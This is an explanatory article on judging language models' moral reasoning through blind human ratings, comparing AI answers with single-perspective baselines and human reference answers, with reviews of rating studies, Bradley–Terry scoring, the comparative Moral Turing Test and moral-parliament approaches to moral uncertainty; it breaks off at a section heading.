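# Judging AI moral reasoning by human ratings against single-perspective answers and human answers

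## What is compared, and how a rating becomes a score

One way to assess an AI system's moral reasoning is to have people judge its answers. Raters read answers to a moral case and then score them or choose between them, usually without knowing who or what wrote each one. The systems are large language models, programs that produce text after training on large amounts of human writing. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, use "moral reasoning" to mean four abilities: picking out the morally relevant facts of a case, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing the considerations that conflict, and recommending a reasonable action that fits the weighing. Most of the published rating studies used models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer systems have replaced those models, so the scores don't describe current systems, and the studies remain of interest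 for their method.

An invented case shows what a rater has to work with. Carol has seen the husband of her friend Denise kissing another woman in a hotel bar. Denise and her husband will sign a mortgage next month. Should Carol tell her? Here is an answer that argues from consequences alone:

> Carol should compare the likely consequences of each choice. Telling Denise will hurt her now and may hurt the friendship, but Denise can still back out of a twenty-five-year loan. If Carol keeps quiet, the affair will probably come out anyway and do more harm. Telling does less harm, so she should tell.

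Another answer brings in several moral viewpoints before it reaches a conclusion:

> Denise could lose a lot of money if she signs without knowing. She also has a claim to know the truth about her own marriage, whatever comes of it. But Carol saw only one kiss, and reporting more than that would be unfair to the husband. A loyal friend would not spread the story either. Carol should tell Denise in private, before the signing, exactly what she saw.

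And an ordinary person might write:

> I'd tell her. I'd hate doing it and she might not speak to me for a while, but if it was me I'd want to know, and I'd be furious to find out my friend knew the whole time. I wouldn't do it by text though.

All of them advise Carol to speak, so they would score the same on a test of the verdict alone, but their reasons differ. The answer based on consequences is a *single-perspective baseline*, a comparison answer based on only one moral theory, value or persona. The answer that weighs the money, the claim to the truth and fairness to the husband is a *multi-perspective answer*. The ordinary person's reply is the *human reference answer*, the human-written text that an AI answer is compared with. Researchers often want that text to represent the *typical thoughtful human*, an ordinary person who has considered the case carefully, rather than an average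 quick reply or an expert's.

### Why there is no answer key

Moral philosophy has no list of correct answers for an evaluator to mark against, as arithmetic does, and it has several rival accounts of what would make an answer correct. Consequentialism judges an action by its results, deontology (duty-based ethics) by the duties or rules it keeps or breaks, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) applies all three to the case of a person in need. A utilitarian, who is a type of consequentialist, would help because helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist because a rule such as the Golden Rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable.

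Professional philosophers have not settled on one of these theories. PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, reports 32% support for deontology, 31% for consequentialism and 37% for virtue ethics, with 34% giving some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one). Philosophers sometimes agree more about cases than about theories. In the same survey, 63% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, 13% would not, and about a quarter gave neither answer.

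In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar review 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. They argue that evaluators should stop looking for a ground truth, except in extreme cases. (An answer that advised Carol to blackmail the husband would count as wrong on any of the theories above.) On most complex moral problems, they argue, reasonable people can disagree. Polling a crowd does not remove the difficulty, because different ways of combining the votes yield different "correct" answers and the combined verdicts may contradict one another. In 52 of the 69 papers, researchers compared a model's judgements with a reference standard. Only seven of the papers used any form of Moral Turing Test, in which blinded judges consider machine and human answers to moral questions.

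Comparison lets raters judge answers without an answer key. A rater can say which of two answers handles Carol's problem better without knowing the right answer. But the result then depends on what the rater takes "better" to mean.

### Two comparisons, two questions

Comparing a multi-perspective answer with a single-perspective baseline tests whether adding perspectives improves an answer. The same model should write both, at similar length, so that little else differs. Single-perspective answers are easy to produce with a prompt. *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023) gave four dilemmas to five of OpenAI's GPT models, first with no guidance and then with an ethical policy and an instruction to resolve the dilemma strictly on that basis. The experiment tested whether the models would reach the resolution each policy implied, but the same kind of prompt would produce a baseline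 for raters. The unguided answers would be a poor choice for the multi-perspective side, since an unguided model may also argue from one viewpoint, so a rating study has to ask for several viewpoints explicitly.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, built a system whose components each answer from a different moral theory and then evaluate the results together. They tested the evaluation step and reported a loss, or error score, 57.3% lower than that of a prompt built on a single value. But they gave worked examples only to the several-theory system, so some of the gain may come from the examples. The figure is also not based on human ratings.

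Comparing an AI answer with a human reference answer tests whether the AI does as well as a person. Here the two answers also differ in vocabulary, length, effort and much else, so it is hard to tell why one won. Success in one comparison does not imply success in the other. A model's multi-perspective advice to Carol could easily beat its own argument from consequences and still lose to the answer from the friend who would never do it by text. A narrow argument from one theory could also beat a careless human reply.

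### The steps of a rating study

Two studies show how researchers compare AI with humans. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with university students in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with members of the public in *Discerning What Matters* and, in a second experiment, also with professional philosophers.

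Researchers first choose cases. Aharoni and colleagues used ten short descriptions of misconduct, half of them moral wrongs such as a robbery at gunpoint and half breaches of convention such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Kilov and colleagues began with 12 vignettes from published work. These might have been in the models' training data, so for the second experiment the team prepared 12 new ones from unpublished material.

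Aharoni and colleagues asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and gave GPT-4 the same prompt. Kilov and colleagues recruited 22 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and collected four to six human responses to each vignette.

Most studies select or edit the answers before showing them to raters. In the student study, two trained raters looked for responses of at least 150 characters that gave a moral reason, scored them for quality and for how much they agreed with them, and kept the best one for each case. For GPT-4, the researchers kept the first response. Because GPT-4 at first wrote much more than the students, they told it to stay within 600 characters, which reduced its average to 405, compared with the students' 324. They also corrected grammar in both the students' and GPT-4's responses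 and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened almost every GPT-4 answer. Kilov and colleagues also chose one human response per vignette, and when several qualified, they took the one with the most extensive and persuasive justification. Because of this selection, a model that beats the human reference answer has beaten a better-than-average human response.

In a *blind rating*, the rater does not learn who or what wrote the answer. Aharoni and colleagues showed the passages side by side without labels, balanced which side the computer's passage appeared on, and did not mention a computer until the quality ratings were complete. Kilov and colleagues called both authors "participants" in their questions to raters, even when one or both were models. They also balanced the order of presentation.

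Studies also differ in who rates the answers and how many pairs each rater compares. The final sample in the student study was 286 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, who each judged all ten pairs. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, 590 people each compared one pair of answers for each of five vignettes. Some evaluators use an *AI judge*, a language model in place of a human rater.

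The wording of the questions determines what the ratings measure. Aharoni and colleagues asked ten questions, including which response the rater agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous, intelligent or trustworthy. Kilov and colleagues asked which answer was better at each of several parts of the reasoning, namely identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, drawing a clear conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. A rater could easily find Carol's plain-spoken friend more trustworthy but think the multi-perspective answer weighed the features better. Both sets of questions measure *perceived quality*, meaning how good raters find an answer, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

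### Scores on a scale and choices between pairs

The last step is to turn the judgements into numbers, and the method depends on how raters gave them. In an *absolute rating*, the rater scores one answer on a fixed scale. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asks for a score from 1, where the reasoning is flawed or the conclusion does not follow, to 4, where the reasoning is convincing. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), online raters scored language models' arguments on a seven-point scale from "Not at all" to "Completely". In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two answers to the same case and picks one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

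An absolute scale can show that both answers are bad, which a pairwise choice cannot. But one person's 5 may be another's 6, and raters may not judge each answer separately. In one case from *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, several models proposed correct morals with similar meanings, yet people scored the more detailed versions higher. *MORABLES* suggests that the raters may have compared the answers with one another, although they were told to assess each alone.

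Pairwise choices avoid the problem of personal scales, and they are simple to score when there are only two sides. Aharoni and colleagues scored each choice −1 if the rater preferred the computer's passage, +1 if they preferred the human's and 0 if they had no preference, then added up the scores for the ten cases. A rater who chose the computer six times and the human three times, with one tie, scores −3. The more common summary is the *win rate*, the share of pairwise comparisons that an answer or system wins.

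With many systems the pairs multiply. Kilov and colleagues had seven in their first experiment (the six models and the human group), which makes 21 pairs, and they planned eight comparisons of each pair on each of 12 vignettes, or 2,016 in all. A raw win rate can mislead when some systems face harder opponents than others, since, as *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) points out in ranking translation systems, it treats all wins as equal. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which also underlies the rankings in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a platform where users vote between the answers of two models. It assigns each system *i* a strength βᵢ and takes the probability that *i* beats *j* to be

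P(*i* beats *j*) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

where e is the constant 2.718… A computer then searches for the strengths that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Ties need a convention, and *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) counts each as half a win.

Suppose a model has a strength of 0.4 and the human reference answers have a strength of 0. Then e^0.4 is about 1.49 and e^0 is 1, so the model should win 1.49 / (1.49 + 1), or about 60%, of its comparisons with the human answers. Strengths of 1.4 and 1.0 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Kilov and colleagues set it at the human answers, so a positive β means that raters favoured the model over the human. *Language Model Council* (2024) describes how strengths can also be used to calculate expected win rates between systems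 that were never compared directly. If a second model's strength is 0.4 higher than the first's, it is 0.8 higher than that of the human answers, and the second model should beat them about 69% of the time.

Converting β back into a win rate guards against reading too much into a ranking. On identifying morally important features in the first experiment, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33, which means winning only about 58 comparisons in 100, even though Kilov and colleagues report a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce so large a lead. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, the top model would beat the bottom one about 61% of the time, but a list of ranks makes the gap look much wider. β also doesn't explain why raters chose as they did. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adjusts its Bradley–Terry scores for measured features of presentation and still warns against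 treating the adjusted scores as pure skill.

People disagree about what a win should count for. Some think the right test is a blind comparison with a human answer. In this test, the *comparative Moral Turing Test*, a machine passes if judges find its moral answers at least as good as a human's. Others expect more of good moral reasoning and think an answer that weighs several perspectives should beat any answer that argues from one. A third group rejects preference as the measure and wants evidence of *moral competence*, the ability to identify what matters morally in a case and to judge and act for those reasons. Some of them look for it with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that an evaluator checks an answer against one by one.

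## The view that matching a human answer in blind ratings is the right test

People who favour the comparative Moral Turing Test think the right question about any AI system that gives moral advice is whether its answer is at least as good as a human's. If Carol asks a chatbot what to do about Denise, for example, it is sensible to compare its answer with a friend's, because most people in her position would otherwise ask a friend.

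### The case for blind preference

Moral questions have no answer key, so an examiner who marks answers against a list of principles must first choose the principles, and a utilitarian would choose different ones from a deontologist. Raters have moral views too, but a large and varied group holds many, and nobody has to pick the correct one before the test begins. One rater may care most about Denise's money and another about her right to the truth, but both can say which answer they would rather a friend received. If most of the group prefer the same answer, that result doesn't depend on one moral theory being true.

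Hiding the author matters because raters' doubts about chatbots might well affect their choices. At the end of the student study, Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to ask an AI system for moral advice. The average was 2.38 on a five-point scale, below the midpoint of "somewhat". Participants also thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62). Yet in the blind ratings, they had preferred GPT-4's passages to the students'.

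Blind ratings also resemble the way people ordinarily use chatbots. Most people who read a chatbot's advice decide whether it persuades them rather than marking it against a checklist. To reproduce the brief, single exchange that people typically have with such a system, Aharoni and colleagues kept GPT-4's default settings and did not tell it to imitate a person. The resemblance is only partial, because a real user knows that a machine wrote the answer and can ask follow-up questions. A defender of the test can reply that a blind rating isolates the quality of the answer, and that researchers can separately study the effect of knowing who wrote it.

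The argument is strongest if raters think before they choose, but survey conditions give them little reason to think for long. Each participant in the student study was paid $3 to make 100 choices about quality (ten questions on each of ten pairs), then guess the author of every passage and explain each guess. Attention checks removed people who weren't reading but couldn't measure how carefully the others had thought.

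### From the Turing test to the comparative version

A computer passes the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950 if human judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral version in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), which the online forum post *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest* quotes at length. They wrote that a Moral Turing Test might "bypass disagreements about ethical standards" by limiting the conversation to morality. The machine counts as a moral agent by this criterion if the interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance.

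Allen, Varner and Zinser then described a version that compares actions instead of conversation. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine actually did, with identifying details removed. Again, the machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. But they saw a flaw in this rule, since an interrogator might recognize the machine by its consistently better behavior.

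An invented example shows how a machine could fail the test by being more honest than people. A machine and a series of people find lost wallets. The machine always returns the wallet with the money in it, while the people keep the cash one time in five. An interrogator who has noticed this pattern compares the machine with one person at a time. In the 20% of pairs where the person kept the cash, the interrogator knows which is the machine. In the other 80%, both were honest, so the interrogator has to guess and is right half the time. The interrogator therefore identifies the machine in 20% + 40% = 60% of pairs, which is better than chance, so the machine fails.

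To fix this, Allen, Varner and Zinser changed the question. In their comparative Moral Turing Test, the interrogator says whether one agent is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if it is not judged the less moral one. The machine with the wallets passes this test easily.

Under this rule, a draw counts as a pass. That seems fair, but it favours the machine in small studies, because a real human advantage may go undetected with few raters. A careful tester would decide in advance how far the machine's ratings may fall below the human's, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger shortfall.

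Average ratings can also hide a harmful answer. A chatbot could give better advice than a person on nine problems and, on the tenth, tell Carol to blackmail the husband. It would still pass on average, although that one answer might do more harm than the other nine do good. A tester who cares about the worst answers has to examine each case separately.

A human standard may also be too low. People often act badly and reason carelessly, so a machine that does no worse may still do badly. Defenders can choose a better human, since the test doesn't require an average one, but they then have to say which human to use and why.

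The rating studies judge what a machine says, although the original proposal had shifted the test from talk to action. Their raters compare written reasons and advice, so a machine can do well by writing sensibly about lost wallets, regardless of how it would act if it found one. Philosophers are still debating the test itself. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot discussed that defence in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* in 2024, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

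### GPT-4 against university students

Aharoni and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic trial of either version, and they tried both on the same people. Before collecting data, they registered predictions that participants would prefer GPT-4's passages to the students' and would be unable to tell which passages came from a computer. The data supported the prediction about preference and contradicted the one about recognition.

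Of the 363 people who agreed to take part, 299 completed the survey, the number given in the paper's abstract. The researchers excluded 13 of them for failing an attention or comprehension check and analysed the answers of the other 286.

One of the ten pairs was about a man who follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, had bad intentions from the start, and took a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. Both passages condemn the robbery, so participants could choose between them only on their reasons and wording.

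Each participant's score on each of the ten quality questions could run from −10 (choosing GPT-4's passage in all ten pairs) to +10 (choosing the student's in all ten). The researchers averaged each participant's ten scores into a measure of overall quality, which had a median of −1.40. The median participant therefore chose GPT-4's passage 1.4 more times than the student's per question, on average. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4's win rate was (10 + 1.4) / 20, or 57%.

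Aharoni and colleagues describe this effect as large, with *r* = −0.64, which seems hard to square with a win rate of 57%. The two figures measure different things. The *r* comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants' scores by their distance from zero and compares the ranks on the two sides. The test produces a standardized score, *z*, and dividing it by the square root of the number of participants gives *r*:

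*r* = *z* / √*n* = −10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64

*r* mainly reflects how consistently participants lean in one direction. If all 286 participants had each favoured GPT-4 by a margin of exactly one pair in ten, *r* would be −1, the most extreme value possible, but the win rate would be only 55%. So most participants leaned towards GPT-4, but usually only slightly.

The size of the lead varied by question. The table gives each question's median score and the corresponding win rate, again counting ties as half a win.

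| Which passage or author was … | Median score | GPT-4's equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| more intelligent | −3 | 65% |
| more rational | −2 | 60% |
| the one the participant agreed with more | −2 | 60% |
| more trustworthy, more virtuous, fairer, a better person (four questions) | −1 | 55% |
| more compassionate, more emotional, more biased (three questions) | 0 | 50% |

Testing ten questions makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, so the researchers required a probability below 0.005 for each, instead of the usual 0.05. Compassion (0.88), emotion (0.056) and bias (0.046) did not meet that threshold. The compassion result is still informative because the sample was large. The mean was −0.1, and the spread of the scores implies a margin of error of about a third of a pair. The students are therefore unlikely to lead by more than about a quarter of a pair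 in ten. Under the rule that a draw counts as a pass, GPT-4 passed on compassion too.

GPT-4 led most clearly on intelligence and rationality, less on the questions about character, and not at all on compassion. Aharoni and colleagues compare this pattern with a description of psychopaths as people who "know the words but not the music". They also note that criminal psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so GPT-4's ability to do the same is poor evidence of moral intelligence.

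Participants' answers to the ten questions were closely related, which the researchers had required before averaging them. The questions may share an underlying quality, or people may have formed a general liking for one passage and let it influence everything they said about its author. General liking cannot be the whole explanation, because the same people rated GPT-4 clearly higher on intelligence but not on compassion.

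GPT-4's lead was larger for moral wrongs such as the robbery than for breaches of convention such as the T-shirt at the funeral. On a scale from −5 to +5, the medians were −0.90 and −0.40, equivalent to win rates of 59% and 54%. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on the moral cases more impartially and with more nuance. But the study mostly tested how well GPT-4 explains obvious wrongs like armed robbery, which require no weighing of competing considerations. Carol's case is harder because she has to weigh Denise's interests against the risk of misjudging what she saw.

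After the quality questions, participants guessed what kind of person had written the passages. They could choose high school students, undergraduates, or graduate students in philosophy, or name another source. The blinding worked, since only seven of the 286 participants suggested a non-human source, while 153 chose undergraduates.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked participants to identify it. The median participant got seven out of ten right, and 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a case about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. The fire case was the only one in which participants did not clearly beat chance.

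GPT-4 therefore failed the Moral Turing Test but passed the comparative version. Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen this combination, though perhaps for a different reason. In the wallet example, the machine can be identified only by its better conduct. GPT-4's passages may have stood out for their quality, as Aharoni and colleagues think possible, or for more superficial features. When asked how the two kinds of passage differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Such features could also have influenced the quality ratings. But participants gave these explanations after the reveal, so they may have been rationalizing.

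### An advice columnist as the reference

Aharoni and colleagues suggested making their test harder by using more complex topics and human writers trained in ethics. Dillion and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. They first asked 501 raters to judge moral explanations from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and from a sample of ordinary Americans, and the raters thought more highly of the model's. They then had 900 raters judge GPT-4o's advice and the published advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*.

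The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's, but no more nuanced. This is better evidence than the student study for the view that a human answer is the right standard, because the columnist gives moral advice for a living and the people who write to the column have real problems. GPT-4o's small lead probably does not come from raters seeing more viewpoints in its advice, since an answer that weighs several moral viewpoints would be expected to seem more nuanced than one that doesn't.

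### Model-written and human-written ways out of a dilemma

Newer models had a much larger lead over people in a different task. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people and models dilemmas with two options and asked for something better than either. Each writer had to propose both a compromise and a reframed alternative. A compromise keeps an important aim of each option and states how to trade them off. A reframed alternative changes the conflict itself, for instance by introducing a new principle, another person with a stake, or a longer time frame.

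Carol's two options are to tell Denise or to keep quiet. A compromise would be to give the husband a week to confess and tell Denise herself if he hasn't by the signing. A reframed alternative would be to persuade Denise to get independent legal advice about what would happen to the house if the couple separated. That would protect Denise's money without settling who should tell her about the kiss.

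The human writers were graduate students or had graduate degrees. They had half an hour of training in the two kinds of proposal, with good and bad examples, and then wrote 20 to 30 words for each. They worked under supervision or shared their screens, to prevent them from using a chatbot. Choi and colleagues reviewed every proposal and kept only those that met the definitions, which left pairs of proposals for 164 dilemmas. The dilemmas came from film plots and from situations an AI system might face. A session covered at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, or roughly four minutes per proposal.

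Thirteen models wrote proposals for the same dilemmas from prompts that set similar requirements and a 25-word limit. The comparison with people used three of these models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B.

The raters were 61 people recruited through Prolific. All had at least a bachelor's degree, native-level English and some experience of comparing pairs of texts. About seven in ten were from the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada. They compared every pair of sources on a set of 100 items. The table shows each source's average win rate in per cent.

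| Source | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, moral acceptability | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 65.5 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 33.8 |

The human proposals competed only against the models' proposals, so a human win rate of 29.3% on compromises means the models won about 71% of those comparisons. For reframed alternatives, the models won about 76%. An individual model's win rate, such as GPT-5's 67.7%, is harder to interpret because it includes comparisons with the other two models as well as with people.

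Raters liked GPT-5's reframed alternatives best overall but judged them hardly more practical than the human ones, and they rated Qwen's as less practical. These feasibility figures need some caution because the four win rates add up to 180. In a complete set of comparisons where each has a winner, they should add up to about 200, as they do in the table's other columns.

In a separate assessment, Choi and colleagues had some of the study's best proposal writers score 100 items using checklists. Human compromises scored 80.0 out of 100 for staying within the practical limits of the situation, not far below the models' 81.8 to 86.5. The gap was much wider on whether a compromise resolved the clash between its aims without creating new ethical problems, where people scored 57.8 and the models 69.0 to 88.5. Philosophy specialists using their own ethical checklists also rated the human proposals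 lowest, at 74.5 on average against 83.1 to 89.2 for the models. Much of the models' advantage may come from following the definitions precisely, which is harder for a person with half an hour of training and four minutes to do it.

This study is less secure as a blind test than the one with students, because the account of the pairwise procedure describes the raters and the questions but does not mention hiding who wrote each text. The texts were also very short. A writer can propose an action in 25 words but can hardly argue for it, so the raters were judging proposals more than moral reasoning.

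Choi and colleagues also had five people consider each dilemma and pick the most appropriate of four options: the two original ones, a compromise and a reframed alternative. Participants picked one of the two additional options 60.4% of the time when people had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. Fifteen language models given the same choices showed a much larger gap, picking an additional option 41.0% of the time when people had written it and 82.0% when GPT-5 had.

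The human-written and GPT-5-written options addressed different dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of authorship. Still, the human result suggests that people can prefer a model's proposal as a piece of writing without being more inclined to act on it. Someone choosing for Carol would want to know which proposal people would act on. The result for the models is a reason to check AI judges against human raters before substituting them here.

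### What a pass establishes

A system passes this test when the chosen raters judge its answers to be at least as good as the chosen reference answers. GPT-4 passed against the best of the students' answers to ten simple questions. GPT-4's answers might still have lost to those of graduate students in philosophy, which the score could not show.

Defenders of the test can accept this limit and still think the result is important, because people act on advice they find convincing. For the same reason, Aharoni and colleagues warn that if people find a machine's moral answers more trustworthy than a person's, they may follow its bad advice without questioning it.

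Defenders also don't have to claim that a system that passes understands morality or would behave as it advises. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered success in moral conversation as a criterion of moral agency, but the rating studies cannot support a conclusion that strong. A commenter under *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest* objected that a psychopath might easily pass such a test. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to show that a machine is good, but it matters less to Carol, who could get sound advice from someone with no conscience as long as that person had no reason to mislead her.

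The same commenter pointed out that a machine could fail merely by saying something controversial. Raters in a slave-owning society might well have preferred an answer that defended slavery to one that condemned it, even without knowing who wrote each. A defender of blind ratings can reply that philosophers and other experts in that society often shared the prejudice, so grading the answers by the experts' principles could have given the same result. That is a fair reply to anyone who proposes using experts instead, but a defender who makes it also concedes that blind preference is evidence of good moral reasoning only to the extent that the raters can recognize it.

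## The view that good moral reasoning should beat any single perspective

A chatbot's advice to Carol could tie with a friend's in blind ratings because both are one-sided. Some people therefore want a stricter test, in which a multi-perspective answer has to beat every single-perspective answer it is compared with.

### The case for several perspectives

Thoughtful people disagree about moral theory, as the philosophers in PhilPeople's survey did, so an answer that assumes one theory offers little to many careful readers. The consequences-only answer was that Carol should speak because the affair would probably come out anyway. If the affair were sure to stay secret and there were no mortgage, the same reasoning could support silence, regardless of whether Denise is owed the truth. A reader who believes she is owed it would think the original advice was right only by luck.

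A conclusion is also more secure when several perspectives support it. If consequences, honesty and loyalty all favour telling Denise, Carol can be wrong about one of them and still have good reason to speak. Considering several perspectives can also improve the details of the advice. In the multi-perspective answer, Carol should speak before the signing because money is at risk, and she should report only what she saw because that is fair to the husband.

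This argument assumes that the perspectives are at least partly independent. A model that has already settled on telling Denise can easily write three arguments for it, and their agreement would then be very little evidence that telling her is right.

One-sided advice is also a practical worry, because people follow it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five changed participants' judgements, whether or not it came with an argument. People who follow advice that readily may not consider the other side on their own.

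### Moral uncertainty and the moral parliament

The idea comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, the problem of what to do when you don't know which moral theory is correct. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several solutions using the case of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has 40% credence (degree of belief) in the view that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork.

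Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the theory she finds most probable. That is the human-welfare view, so she orders the pork pie, although she thinks it 60% likely that doing so is wrong. Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible. She gives the linguine a 50% chance of being permissible, higher than either other dish, because the vertebrate view and the ban on pork both permit it.

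Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. On the human-welfare view, Kira risks only a slightly less enjoyable dinner, but on the animal-welfare views she may be contributing to the mistreatment and slaughter of creatures that matter morally. A rule called Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness does account for the stakes. Each dish gets a number under each theory for how worthy of choice it is. Kira multiplies each number by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each dish, and picks the dish with the highest total. Newberry and Ord think this would plausibly be the curry. However, the rule needs a common scale for all the theories, and philosophers have no widely accepted way to build one. An extreme theory, such as one on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, could also dominate Kira's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false.

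My Favourite Theory is the philosophical counterpart of a single-perspective baseline, and one objection applies to both. Suppose someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite theory. A researcher who uses "the best single theory" as a baseline likewise has to decide what counts as one theory. Someone using only virtue ethics could consider honesty, kindness and loyalty in Carol's case, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as one perspective or three.

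Nick Bostrom proposed the *moral parliament* in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Theories get delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in each, so in a parliament of 100, Kira's human-welfare view has 40 seats and the ban on pork has 20. Before they vote, the delegates can propose new options, agree on a compromise, or trade their support on one question for support on another.

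Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of being chosen. Small parties keep some influence, and even a majority has a reason to bargain because it might lose. For example, the human-welfare delegates care only mildly about Kira's dinner, so they might give up the pork pie in return for support on something that matters more to them.

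Some decisions allow a simpler compromise. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. Carol can't split her decision about whether to tell Denise the truth in this way, but her delegates could look for another option, such as giving the husband a chance to confess first.

The parliament is a procedure for reaching a decision, and it does not predict how people will rate that decision. Raters could find the delegates' compromise muddled and prefer a clear argument from one theory. The claim that several perspectives are better than one therefore has to be tested, and the meaning of the test depends on which answers serve as the baseline.

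### What each baseline isolates

The most direct baseline is a prompt that limits the model to one theory. Its wording can be close to that of a prompt that asks for several. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, lists one option that tells the model to select the framework it judges most defensible "and reason exclusively within it", and another that tells it to evaluate the issue from multiple frameworks and compare their conclusions. If the prompts are otherwise the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the number of theories. The researcher can also name the theory instead of leaving the choice to the model, but then has to repeat the test with other theories, because one might be unusually weak on the chosen cases.

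In a persona baseline, the model answers as one kind of person, such as a retired nurse or a young lawyer. Comparison with this baseline tests whether combining different people's outlooks improves an answer. It is a poor test of whether combining moral theories does, since the nurse may already care about consequences, duties and character.

Using the model's default answer as the baseline tests whether asking for several perspectives improves on what users already get. This is the most useful comparison for a company deciding whether to change its chatbot. But a default answer may already cover several views. If it does, and the multi-perspective answer fails to beat it, the result doesn't show whether that answer would beat a single-perspective one.

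Some evidence suggests that models' default answers draw on a narrow range of values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They reworded the dilemmas to make them harder for models to recognize, then asked ten models for verdicts and short rationales, matching the number of human comments on each dilemma. They sorted the values in the rationales into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while the people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's.

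These figures compare models with a crowd, which limits what they show about any one answer. Each dilemma averaged about 32 human judgements. Thirty-two people who each mention a different value look diverse as a group, even if none of them weighed one value against another. A typical thoughtful person might use fewer values in one answer than a model does. The models also had to give a verdict and a concise explanation. No one rated whether the rationales with less common values were better.

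Russo and colleagues then added to each prompt a sample of the values that people raise on the same topic. In a preprint of the same paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that this reduced the top ten values' share from 81.6% to 51.3%. But each reply used only a few values, so much of the variety was between replies rather than within them. They acknowledge that users often receive just one reply and suggest combining several perspectives in it.

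For a system made of several models, the best single member is a demanding baseline, because it tests whether combining the models achieves more than picking the right one. Russo and colleagues also measured the gap between the share of people who found an act acceptable and the share of model replies that called it acceptable. A council of all the models had an average gap of 0.22, well below the individual models' average of 0.29 but only slightly below the 0.23 of the best one, OpenAI's o1.

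A majority vote uses the same contributors as the combined system but ignores their reasons. If two of three delegates in Carol's case vote "tell her", the vote produces that verdict without an explanation. Comparing the vote with a system that weighs the delegates' arguments isolates the effect of weighing them. But the vote is a baseline only for verdicts, so someone would have to write an explanation before raters could compare the reasoning.

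### Automated Parliaments

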